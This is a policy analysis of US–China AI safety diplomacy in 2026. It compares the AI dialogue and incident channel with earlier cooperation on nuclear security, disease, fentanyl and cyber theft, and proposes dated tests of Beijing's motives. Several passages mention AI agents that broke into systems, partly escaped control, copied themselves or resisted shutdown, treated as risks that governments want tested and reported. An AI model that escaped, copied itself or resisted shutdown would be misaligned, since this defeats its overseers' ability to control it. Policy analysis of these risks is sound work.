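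Beijing's restraint may have little to do with AI safety. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was its best hope. The Straits Times report that quotes her, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, also describes Xi meeting Trump at the airport, an honour he had not given any other foreign leader. A government trying to keep an American president friendly would probably agree to talk about AI even if it did not fear losing control of the technology.

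The rule also shows how divided the American side is. Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue, had complained publicly that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. So the official Beijing has to trust on AI incidents also wants tighter limits on its access to chips, which will make it hard for Chinese negotiators to treat safety and chips as separate subjects.

### Shenzhen

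Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, with trade, Iran and American farm exports also on the agenda. Xi said that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Xinhua's English version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump wanted to expand cooperation on farm products, energy and AI, according to a Bulgarian paraphrase of the Chinese account in 24 Chasa. So even Beijing's account attributes the call for human control only to Xi, and it makes Trump's interest in AI sound commercial.

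Bessent made a stronger claim the next day, saying the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from the end of November, notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Xi may have said what Bessent remembers, or Bessent may have taken a general remark about human control as a promise about weapons.

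If the agreement is real, it covers much more than Lima did, but nobody has explained what it requires. It might let a commander approve a whole operation at once, or it might require confirmation of every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

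An incident that CNN reported in September, and CCTV repeated to its Chinese audience, shows why "involved" may not be enough. An American intelligence analyst used a chatbot that wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo, and US forces prepared to board the ship, suspecting it carried nuclear material. An officer discovered the mistake just before they acted. People were involved at every stage, and one of them prevented the boarding, but others had already passed on the chatbot's error.

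### Whether the November round took place

In September, both governments said the next exchange in the AI dialogue would take place in November. By early December, neither was known to have announced one. Other US–China bodies did announce their November meetings. The new Board of Trade met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Military officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea and agreed on an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

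The AI officials may have met quietly, as Rubio's remarks suggest they had before. The governments may instead count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the November exchange, or they may have missed the date. There is no published agenda, list of participants or result, and no sign that the incident channel has opened.

Relations have since worsened. On 30 November, the State Department, the Homeland Security Department and the US Trade Representative warned American companies of growing risks in China, including prosecution and loss of assets. Mediafax's *Confiscări de active, urmăriri penale și interdicții de călătorie*, a Romanian version of a Reuters report, notes that the Treasury and the Commerce Department, unusually, did not join the warning. China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of smearing the country's business environment. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami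 on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia, and the trade truce now runs until 10 January.

### Whether fear produced the results

| Result | Level | What explains it best |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | 1 | American worry about runaway AI, which Chinese delegates dismissed |
| Lima agreement, November 2024 | 4, with no means of checking | Fear of accidental nuclear war |
| Agreement to hold a dialogue, May 2026 | 1 | Alarm about hacking after Mythos |
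| AI exchange in New York, September 2026 | 1 | The same alarm, worry about runaway agents, and a summit four days away |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | 2, promised but not known to be working | Break-ins by AI agents, and fear of mistaking an accident for an attack |
| Human involvement in military operations, November 2026 | 4, on Bessent's word only | Fear of battlefield errors, and the wish for a result to announce |

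Nothing has reached level three, where Bessent has only said what he expects, or level five.

Summit diplomacy could explain most of the 2026 results even if neither government feared AI. Leaders who meet three times in a year need something to announce, and a dialogue is easy to agree on. The same meetings produced a trade board, a plan for tariff cuts and promises on drug control. Chan even suggests that Trump's confidence helped, because his belief that America is ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks on AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two governments can achieve in their current relationship.

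But diplomacy doesn't explain why the two leaders chose this subject. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI less than two weeks before he agreed to a channel for AI incidents. The summer's break-ins by American AI agents are the most likely reason he set aside his dislike of the topic. They involved a partial loss of control, but they were also cyberattacks, which would worry even a government that had never thought about runaway AI.

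The governments' definition of an incident would help to distinguish fear of hacking from fear of losing control of AI. If it covers only damage to hospitals, banks and power grids, worry about hacking is enough to explain the channel. If the governments also promised to report cases where an AI copies itself without causing harm, that would be much better evidence that they fear losing control.

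## Earlier cooperation against shared dangers

The United States and China have cooperated against shared dangers before, most successfully in small civilian projects and least successfully in matters close to military power. The strength of their fear doesn't explain this difference well. China helped restrict fentanyl, which kills far more Americans than Chinese, but refused a phone call during a military incident that could have harmed both countries.

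The same five questions apply to each of the six cases below:

- Did both sides fear the danger?
- What did they agree?
- Could each check what the other did?
- Did the cooperation survive a political crisis?
- Did it reduce the danger?

### Nuclear security

Nuclear security means keeping bomb material away from thieves and terrorists. China supplied Iran, Pakistan, Syria, Ghana and Nigeria with miniature research reactors that ran on weapons-grade uranium. Research reactors often stand on university campuses with little protection, so the United States and China both had reason to worry about theft.

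In 2009 the United States and China agreed to convert these reactors to a fuel that nobody could use directly in a bomb. Under the deal, which Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress describe in *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, the United States would pay $1.7 million and build a facility in China for testing the new fuel, and China would pay to convert the reactors it had supplied. In the Nigerian reactor, engineers cut the share of uranium-235, the isotope that makes a bomb possible, from 90 to 13 per cent. They had to put in almost ten times as much uranium to keep the reactor as useful as before. The teams converted a prototype in China in 2016, then the reactors in Ghana in 2017 and Nigeria in 2018.

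The removals were easy to check because inspectors could watch the old fuel leave. In Nigeria, international inspectors and experts from four countries monitored the loading of more than a kilogram of highly enriched uranium onto a cargo plane to China, according to the NNSA, the American agency responsible for nuclear security (NNSA 2018). About a kilogram had gone back to China from Ghana the year before (NNSA 2017).

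The gain was small, since a kilogram is far too little for a bomb and NNSA had removed or accounted for more than 6,725 kilograms of bomb material worldwide by the end of 2018. In June 2020 the reactors in Iran, Pakistan and Syria, arguably the three countries where it matters most, still used weapons-grade fuel.

The two governments also built a training centre outside Beijing, which opened in March 2016. Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center goes online* (2016) put its capacity at about 2,000 trainees a year from China and the region. The two sides had held more than 50 training sessions and technical exchanges before it opened, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Secretary Moniz and Chinese Atomic Energy Authority Open New Nuclear* (2016). But Zhang (2016), in *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation*, pointed out that the cooperation had reached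 every area except the military, arguably the most important.

China had once been more open about its weapons. Yanliang Pan recounts in a history of nuclear diplomacy for The Foreign Service Journal that a Chinese physicist arranged for American scientists and intelligence staff to visit nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities. This is the best precedent for the access that level five (verifying limits) would need. But what the visitors learned about China's test tunnels later helped Washington estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely, and a Chinese official asked to let foreign inspectors into an AI data centre might remember that.

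The reactor work continued in 2018 even as Washington heavily restricted civil nuclear exports to China, citing stolen technology and possible military use, but the longer decline in relations ended it. NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, says strategic competition has "derailed official engagement" on nuclear security. Cooperation in this case, the most successful of the six, now consists mostly of talks between experts, such as an unofficial meeting that NTI helped to run at the Beijing centre in July 2026. Thorpe (2026) reports that the experts there agreed that humans must stay involved in every decision AI makes in a nuclear facility.

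### Disease control

Disease control is the closest precedent for China and the United States warning each other of AI incidents. When SARS appeared in southern China in late 2002, officials hid its extent for months, and it killed nearly 800 people worldwide. The epidemic left both governments afraid of another. American and Chinese specialists worked together in Beijing, and in 2005 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted rules requiring countries to report an event within 24 hours of judging that it might become an international emergency.

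The arrangement worked fairly well in 2013, when China promptly reported a new bird flu, H7N9, and shared its genetic sequence. It worked much worse with Covid-19. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the disease. The United States had in the preceding years weakened its own early warning by cutting its disease-control staff in Beijing. The two governments then spent much of the pandemic blaming each other.

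Strong fear and a clear rule weren't enough to ensure an early warning because the people who first saw the danger had reasons to keep quiet, and the WHO can't send inspectors into a country without permission. An AI incident channel would have the same weakness. Beijing could intend to warn Washington and still hear too late from a company or local official who feared punishment.

### Commercial cyber theft

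The 2015 accord on cyber theft addressed an American fear. American officials said China was stealing trade secrets from American companies on a huge scale, which China denied. China probably feared sanctions, which Barack Obama threatened even as he announced the deal, according to Spetalnick and Martina (2015), in *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*.

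Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking, and to respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* adds that senior officials were to meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of those responses. This review was a sensible provision, and nobody has announced a similar one for the AI channel.

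Checking the main promise was much harder. A victim can't easily prove who broke into its network, and the word "knowingly" lets a government disown hackers who work for it indirectly. Obama was right to ask at the time, "Are words followed by action?" (Associated Press, *Obama, China's Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying*, 2015).

China seems to have kept, for a while, its promise in a 2015 accord with the United States not to hack companies for trade secrets. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that Chinese break-ins had fallen sharply, but the fall had begun about a year before the accord, so the threat of sanctions or changes within China may have caused it. In 2018 the Justice Department charged two hackers it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials accused China of breaking its promise. According to the Los Angeles Times, the American government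 now believes that its cyber negotiations with China under Obama left American companies worse off.

### What China suspended in August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and regards such visits as support for the island's independence. OPB's *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi's Taiwan visit* (2022) reported that China began military exercises in six zones off Taiwan's coasts and fired missiles. China also imposed sanctions on Pelosi and her family.

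On 5 August it also cut off eight kinds of cooperation with the United States, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists. It cancelled three military exchanges:

- talks between regional commanders;
- talks on defence policy;
- meetings on military safety at sea.

It suspended five civilian ones:

- the return of illegal immigrants;
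- legal assistance in criminal cases;
- work against transnational crime;
- work against drugs;
- talks on climate change.

None of the civilian subjects concerned Taiwan. Washington wanted cooperation on most of them, such as taking back migrants and stopping drug chemicals, more than Beijing did, so China could suspend it without losing much. The military cancellations are harder to explain as a way of limiting harm, since they came while missiles were flying near Taiwan and the risk of an accidental clash was unusually high. The Foreign Ministry called its measures justified and not excessive (Wang, 2022, *China cancels range of US exchanges after slapping sanctions on Pelosi*).

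Beijing did not suspend cooperation on nuclear security or disease control. It may have wanted to protect them, or it may have thought too little was left of either to be worth suspending. The climate talks resumed after Xi and Joe Biden met in Bali that November. Work on drugs and most military exchanges did not resume until they met in Woodside a year later.

The United States has also bargained over shared dangers. In 2025, Donald Trump put a tariff on Chinese goods to force China to do more about fentanyl. But withholding help because of an unrelated dispute threatens an AI channel more than a tariff meant to get help against a danger. Running the channel carefully would not stop a country from withholding help for that reason.

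### Climate

In November 2014 Obama and Xi jointly announced national emissions targets. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's emissions would stop rising around 2030. They announced further steps in 2015, shortly before the Paris Agreement. Both governments said they feared climate change, though neither treated it as an emergency.

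Each country chose its own target, and neither could punish the other for missing it. Outsiders could still check progress fairly well because satellites and energy statistics make it hard to hide a country's emissions for long, whereas a data centre full of AI chips is much easier to hide.

Climate diplomacy between the United States and China was fragile. Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement twice, and China suspended climate talks because of a dispute over Taiwan. Yet China kept building solar and wind power faster than any other country, because it wanted the industries, the energy and the cleaner air. American emissions fell, though by less than promised, and China's kept rising for years after 2014. The lasting benefits came mostly from what each country did for its own reasons, which is similar to Matt Sheehan's idea of "AI safety in parallel."

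### Fentanyl

Fentanyl is the clearest case of cooperation without shared fear, since China has no epidemic comparable to that in the United States. In 2019 China placed all fentanyl-related substances under legal control, partly "to respond to the U.S. side's concern", a phrase quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2021).

China's 2019 control on fentanyl worked against direct shipments to the United States. China was the source of 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl that American officials seized from incoming shipments in 2016 and 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). After 2019, officials found almost none coming directly from China. But Chinese suppliers switched to selling precursors, the chemicals used to make the drug, to criminal groups in Mexico. Many precursors also have legal uses, which makes them much harder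 to ban.

Vanda Felbab-Brown writes in Brookings' *The limits of renewed US-China counternarcotics cooperation* (2024) that China wanted lower tariffs from Trump and less strategic competition from Biden in return for its cooperation. When it got neither, it became less willing to act against traffickers, and by the end of 2021 it had lost interest. After the August 2022 suspension, she writes, China also deliberately neglected enforcement at home. China resumed cooperation in November 2023, when the United States lifted sanctions on a Chinese forensic institute it had accused of complicity in abuses in Xinjiang.

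The exchange of favours has since become more explicit. Washington cut its fentanyl tariff by ten percentage points from 10 November 2025, under a deal described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). In a notice dated the same day, China restricted exports of 13 precursor chemicals to North America. Geopolitechs' *China export controlled more fentanyl precursor to enforce the Kuala Lumpur Deal* (2025) translates the notice. China added three more chemicals around Trump's visit in May 2026 and two in September, days before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Associated Press' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Supreme Court had struck down the tariff in February, so China kept adding controls after that reward had gone, though it still had summits to prepare for.

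American officials can check some of China's counternarcotics cooperation by reading the lists of chemicals and seeing what happens when they pass on a tip. Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) reports that the American side gave China information on two suspects in May 2026 and that Chinese police arrested 21 people in a connected case in August. But American officials can't see how consistently China enforces its rules, and the State Department called enforcement "uneven and opaque" in 2025.

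About 37,400 Americans died from overdoses of synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, in 2025, 52 per cent below the peak in the year to June 2023. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) combines government data with Reddit discussions and suggests that a major supply disruption, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", accounts for much of the early decline. The notice translated by Geopolitechs can't have caused that decline, because it came two years later.

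The timing also makes it hard to credit the renewed cooperation. The disruption began in mid- or late 2023, but China officially refused to cooperate until that November. Chinese authorities may have acted before the announcement, but other things changed too, including treatment and access to naloxone, which reverses overdoses. Liu (2026), in *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis*, concludes that Chinese controls may have contributed but that nobody has shown they reduced American deaths.

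### Military crisis lines

The two defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. Neither government wants an accidental war, so shared fear ought to have helped most here.

On 4 February 2023 an American warplane shot down a Chinese balloon off the Atlantic coast. Washington said it was for surveillance, while Beijing said it was a weather balloon that had drifted off course. The Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between the two defence chiefs, but China declined, according to Philstar's *China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing* (2023). A Chinese military spokesman said the American action had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue, according to The Washington Times (2023).

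China's reason for refusing the call is more worrying than the refusal itself. Its spokesman cited bad relations, which were why American officials wanted to talk. If Beijing applied the same standard to AI, it might refuse a call about a serious incident because the incident had angered it.

The refusal had limited consequences because the balloon was already down and the two governments had other ways of reaching each other. Military contacts have since recovered. The two countries have not gone to war, so it is impossible to say whether the telephone link has ever made a war less likely.

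### The six cases compared

| Case | Did both fear the danger? | What did they agree? | Could they check? | Did it survive a crisis? | Did it reduce the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security | Yes, moderately | Convert reactors; build a training centre | Yes, for the fuel | For a while; official work has since stopped | Yes, slightly |
| Disease control | Yes, strongly | Work together and report outbreaks quickly | Only with the host's permission | Badly weakened by Covid-19 | In 2013, probably; in 2020, little |
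| Climate | Yes, moderately | National targets | Fairly well | Talks stopped and restarted; work at home continued | Somewhat, mostly through work at home |
| Fentanyl | Mainly the United States | Control the drug, then its precursors | Partly | No; suspended from 2022 to 2023 | Direct shipments, yes; deaths, uncertain |
| Cyber theft | Mainly the United States | No commercial hacking | Poorly | No | Perhaps briefly |
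| Military crisis lines | Yes, strongly | A telephone link and regular talks | Yes, since a refused call is obvious | No; later restored | Unknown |

Low military value is the explanation that best fits these results. Reactor fuel for universities, virus samples, solar panels and drug chemicals give neither side much of an advantage in a war, and cooperation on all four achieved something. Hacking and military communications are close to the centre of the rivalry, and cooperation on them did worst under pressure.

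Cooperation seems to last longer when each country benefits from its own efforts regardless of what the other does, though this seems to matter less for whether cooperation starts. China's clean energy industry continued through several breakdowns in climate diplomacy because China wanted it anyway. The fentanyl controls brought China little direct benefit, so it expected something in return for them and was quick to withhold its help.

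A narrow technical subject isn't enough by itself, because the cyber accord and the telephone link were both narrow and neither held up well. Of the four factors, strong fear is the worst guide to whether cooperation will last. Both countries dread pandemics and accidental war, but this didn't produce prompt warnings in 2020 or an answered call in 2023. Fear may still have helped start the arrangements, since governments rarely set up a crisis line for something that doesn't worry them.

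Six chosen cases can't prove any of this. The judgments in the table are debatable, and the features overlap. The reactor project, for example, was narrow, civilian and useful to both sides. Luck could also explain a good fit. If none of the four features mattered and each had a 50 per cent chance of matching the outcome in any one case, a given feature would match at least five of the six outcomes about 11 per cent of the time (7/64). At least one of the four would do so about 37 per cent of the time (1 − (57/64)⁴).

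### Where AI fits

A limit on frontier AI would share few features with the earlier efforts that succeeded. The most capable models are useful for hacking and intelligence work, so a limit on them would be more like the cyber accord than the reactor conversions. Compliance would also be hard to verify, and a country that complied alone would be at a disadvantage.

Some safety work looks more like the reactor project. Tests of whether an agent stays inside its sandbox are narrow and technical, and each country would want its own agents to pass them regardless of what the other did. But the reactor project was easier to verify because its result was physical. Inspectors watched the uranium go into a cask, whereas a laboratory that reports that its model is safe may have tested it badly or tested a different one.

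The precedents for the AI incident channel are less encouraging, because a government might fail to report an incident, as has happened in disease control, or fail to answer a call, as happened in 2023. Yang writes that, by several accounts, the channel amounted in September 2026 to an open line between Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff. The two men also run the trade talks, so a serious trade dispute could stop communication on the line even if neither government had any complaint about AI.

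Whether cooperation survives a crisis may depend largely on which side seems to want it more. Most of what China suspended in August 2022 was civilian work that Washington wanted more than Beijing did. In July 2026 Chinese commentators were already saying that the Americans wanted AI talks because they feared losing their advantage. If officials in Beijing believe that, the AI dialogue would be an obvious thing to suspend in the next crisis over Taiwan, however much they fear losing control of AI themselves.

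## What the view predicts

Nothing could disprove the claim that China fears losing control of AI if every speech by Xi counts as evidence for it but years without a binding rule don't count against it. Proponents of working with China can make the claim testable by saying what Beijing should have done by a given date if they are right.

Three readings of the Party-state fit most of what it has said and done so far:

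- High priority: China's leaders fear losing control of AI and will give up some growth, speed or secrecy to prevent it.
- Low priority: they fear it, but growth, catching up with the United States and political security come first.
- Diplomacy: they talk about it mainly because this helps China abroad, for example by making Washington look reckless.

Only the high-priority reading would probably support a limit on frontier AI, but even a government interested only in diplomacy would agree to talk.

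No single account of China's motives will fit every ministry. In a November 2026 essay that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic, Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, criticizes Western commentators who think China cares only about protecting the Party. She cites a September report on frontier risks, linked to the Cyberspace Administration, that covers catastrophic loss of control over superintelligent AI. But the minister of state security left that danger off his own list the same month. The tests therefore concern what Beijing ends up doing, whichever ministry gets its way.

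### Eight tests of Beijing

| Observation and deadline | If high priority | If low priority | If diplomacy | Counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI talks continue through the chip dispute, by 31 March 2027 | Yes | Probably | Probably, while relations with Trump are good | Neither government confirms a session |
| The final export list bans AI that can escape or copy itself, by 30 June 2027 | Yes, and a similar limit at home follows | Yes, for exports only | Beijing trades the ban away | The final list omits the ban |
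| A staffed incident channel carries a real warning, by 31 December 2027 | Beijing reports a Chinese incident early | Beijing reports one that has already done damage | Beijing only complains about American incidents | A serious incident becomes public and the other side had no warning |
| A binding duty to report dangerous AI behaviour, by 31 December 2027 | Covers internal tests, even without damage | Covers damage only | Guidance only | No duty, or one limited to damage |
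| The agent standard covers resistance to shutdown, by 31 December 2027 | Developers must prove they can stop an agent | Covers leaks and misused tools | The same as low priority | The final text has no such requirement |
| Three of DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai publish tests for self-copying and resisting shutdown, by 31 December 2027 | Yes, under official pressure | One or two do | General statements about safety | Fewer than three publish results for their best model |
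| A developer halts a training run or release over a failed control test, by 31 December 2028 | At least one case | Only after an accident | None | No confirmed case |
| Foreign experts check a Chinese laboratory or data centre, by 31 December 2028 | Yes, if Americans accept the same | Tests of models, but no visits | Agreement in principle, with no date | Beijing refuses an equal offer |

The deadlines are a matter of judgement, but Beijing can act fast. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed the new export controls and required companies to register exports of the listed technologies from that day. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list. Passing a law takes longer than issuing a ministry notice, but the end-of-2027 deadline allows more than a year.

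Continued talks would be the weakest evidence for this view, because Beijing has reasons to keep talking that are unrelated to runaway AI. According to Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian summary of an article in the American magazine of that name, many Chinese foreign policy specialists expect American hostility to return when Trump leaves office, if not sooner. Beijing therefore wants practical results that a later president might choose to keep. An AI dialogue would serve that aim whether or not Xi fears losing control of AI.

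It can even be hard to tell whether talks have met their deadline. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes September statements in which the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026". A quiet meeting in October would have met only the American deadline.

Whether the two countries use the incident channel is a better test than whether they set it up. They made little use of their military hotline after agreeing to restore it in November 2023, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. EconoTimes reports that Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. Such warnings are the right standard, because Beijing would give up little by using the channel to complain about OpenAI.

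Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Outsiders may therefore never hear about a channel that works well, so a lack of public news alone shouldn't count as failure.

The reporting duty may come first. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the agency was speeding up legislation to cover AI models from development to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report on the briefing, adds that developers and operators would have to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get a transition period, so a law passed in 2027 should count towards the prediction even if it takes effect later. Wang also called for countries to coordinate on reporting vulnerabilities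 (漏洞通报), warning of risks (风险预警) and responding to them, according to the Chinese text carried by Sina Finance.

But "incidents" could mean leaked data or chatbots that break content rules. Beijing's binding rules have often dealt with everyday risks to consumers, and new ones still do. On 2 December the industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard that would stop humanoid robots from encouraging emotional dependence, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). A law on AI incidents would support the high-priority reading only if it named behaviour such as self-copying or resisting shutdown.

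The same caution applies to published tests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark that addresses data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Scores on those problems wouldn't be evidence that China fears losing control of AI. Developers may also start publishing more test results for legal reasons. Sacks reports that China's highest court ruled in September that producers and sellers of AI can be liable for harm to people or property, and that some academics with government ties want developers to have to prove they weren't at fault. A company facing that burden would want test results to show a judge, even if it had never worried about losing control of AI.

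A halted training run would be the most convincing of the eight but the easiest to hide. It should count only if the company, a regulator or several credible reports confirm it. Chinese companies sometimes withdraw products to satisfy regulators. Sacks writes that some removed AI agents from app stores altogether because they were anxious to comply with new rules on companion chatbots. If officials were as strict about loss of control, similar withdrawals should follow.

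Sacks also notes that Chinese rules often respond to incidents in China, as when taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's driverless cars. A proponent could excuse a missed deadline by saying that no Chinese model had caused a scare. But this excuse fits the low-priority reading better, because a government that ranked the danger high would have acted after the American escapes of 2026, without waiting for one of its own.

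### How much a law or a speech should count

Suppose an observer initially gives each of the three readings a probability of about 33 per cent. Xi then gives another speech about keeping AI under human control. The observer thinks the chance of such a speech was 90 per cent if the high-priority reading is true, 80 per cent if the low-priority reading is true and 70 per cent if the diplomacy reading is true. To update, the observer multiplies each reading's initial probability by the chance of the speech under that reading, then divides each result by the sum of all three so that they add up to 100 per cent.

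Some time later, China passes a binding law that makes developers report dangerous AI behaviour. The observer puts the chances of that at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. All of these chances are invented.

| | High priority | Low priority | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the speech | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| After the speech and the law | 70% | 21% | 9% |

The speech barely changes the result because Xi would probably give it under any of the readings. It is only about 1.3 times as likely under high priority as under diplomacy (0.9 ÷ 0.7). The law is six times as likely under high priority (0.6 ÷ 0.1), because companies would have to admit embarrassing failures and officials would have to deal with them. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners could do that more easily with a speech.

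About seven independent speeches would shift the odds between high priority and diplomacy as much as the law. But Xi's speeches aren't independent, because a leader who has adopted a line tends to repeat it, so an observer learns almost nothing new from the seventh.

If the law has not passed by the end of 2027, the observer should also update, using the chances of *not* seeing it by then, which are 0.4 under high priority, 0.8 under low priority and 0.9 under diplomacy. High priority then falls from 38 to 22 per cent, while low priority and diplomacy rise to about 39 per cent each. The drop is smaller than the rise would have been if the law had passed, because even a frightened government might take longer than expected to pass one.

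The 0.1 is probably the least well-supported number in this example. Beijing likes to know what its companies are doing, and it might want incident reports in order to catch hackers or avoid embarrassment. If the chances of the law were 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the probability of high priority would be only 50 per cent, with low priority at 30 and diplomacy at 20. This is another reason to look at what a law covers. A worry about hackers would not easily explain a duty to report harmless self-copying in a laboratory, so the original numbers would suit that kind of law better.

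### Two tests of Washington

Beijing can't accept an offer that nobody has made, and its refusals may be answers to American ones. Washington therefore needs tests of its own, with the same deadline of 31 December 2027:

- The United States publicly offers China equal limits on the largest training runs, or equal outside checks, without requiring China to stay behind.
- Federal law requires AI companies to report incidents involving loss of control, and Washington has technical staff at its end of the incident channel.

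The first seems unlikely under Trump. On 20 November Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. He is unlikely to offer to give up a lead he sees as a defence. Some Democrats want to go much further than equal limits. In late November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, saying this "can't wait until 2027". Even if the new Congress agreed with her, Trump could veto the bill.

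The second is more plausible, because a reporting law would help Americans whatever China did. If it fails, Washington will have little standing to complain that Beijing doesn't send warnings.

A refusal by Beijing to let foreign experts into a data centre would be nearly worthless as evidence if Washington had offered nothing in return, because almost any Chinese government would refuse. The chances of a refusal under the three readings might then be 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, and an observer who started with equal confidence in the readings should still give each about a third. The refusal would be quite strong evidence if Washington had first opened an American data centre on the same terms. The chances might then be 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, and the refusal would lower the observer's confidence in the high-priority reading to 19 per cent.

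Washington could also walk out of the dialogue, which Sheehan thinks it should do if Chinese officials treat the talks only as a way to trade safety work for chips. If Beijing considers loss of control a high priority, it should keep tightening its rules at home after a walkout, because a runaway Chinese model would threaten China whether or not the talks continued. If its safety work is a diplomatic tool, that work should fade once there is nothing to gain from it.

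### What experts have forecast

In 2026, several specialists made forecasts about US–China agreements without giving numerical probabilities. In July, Sheehan judged that binding agreements were probably out of reach for now. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit in November, Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP he thought a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" any time soon, The Straits Times reported.

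Others expected less from the November round. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was for each country to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them at home. Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no major breakthroughs but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sisson was right about written results, since none had appeared by early December. It is harder to tell whether the talks met Bresnick's goal, because the two sides may have had that conversation in private.

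In the same AFP report, investment fund founder Stephen Wu named two signs anyone can check: whether the text on the channel defines an "incident", and "who sits at each end". Neither government had published these details by early December. Trump and Xi's December meeting in Miami is the next obvious occasion for them to do so.

No one could score Chan's forecast without a date. A fair version might be that the two governments will sign no binding limit on frontier AI by the end of 2028. That would probably come true, but it wouldn't help us choose between the three readings, because a treaty could fail under any of them, and Washington could be the one to refuse. A conditional forecast would be more useful. Forecasters could estimate the chance that Beijing would accept equal limits within a year of a public American offer, and their answers would show how much of their pessimism is about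 China.
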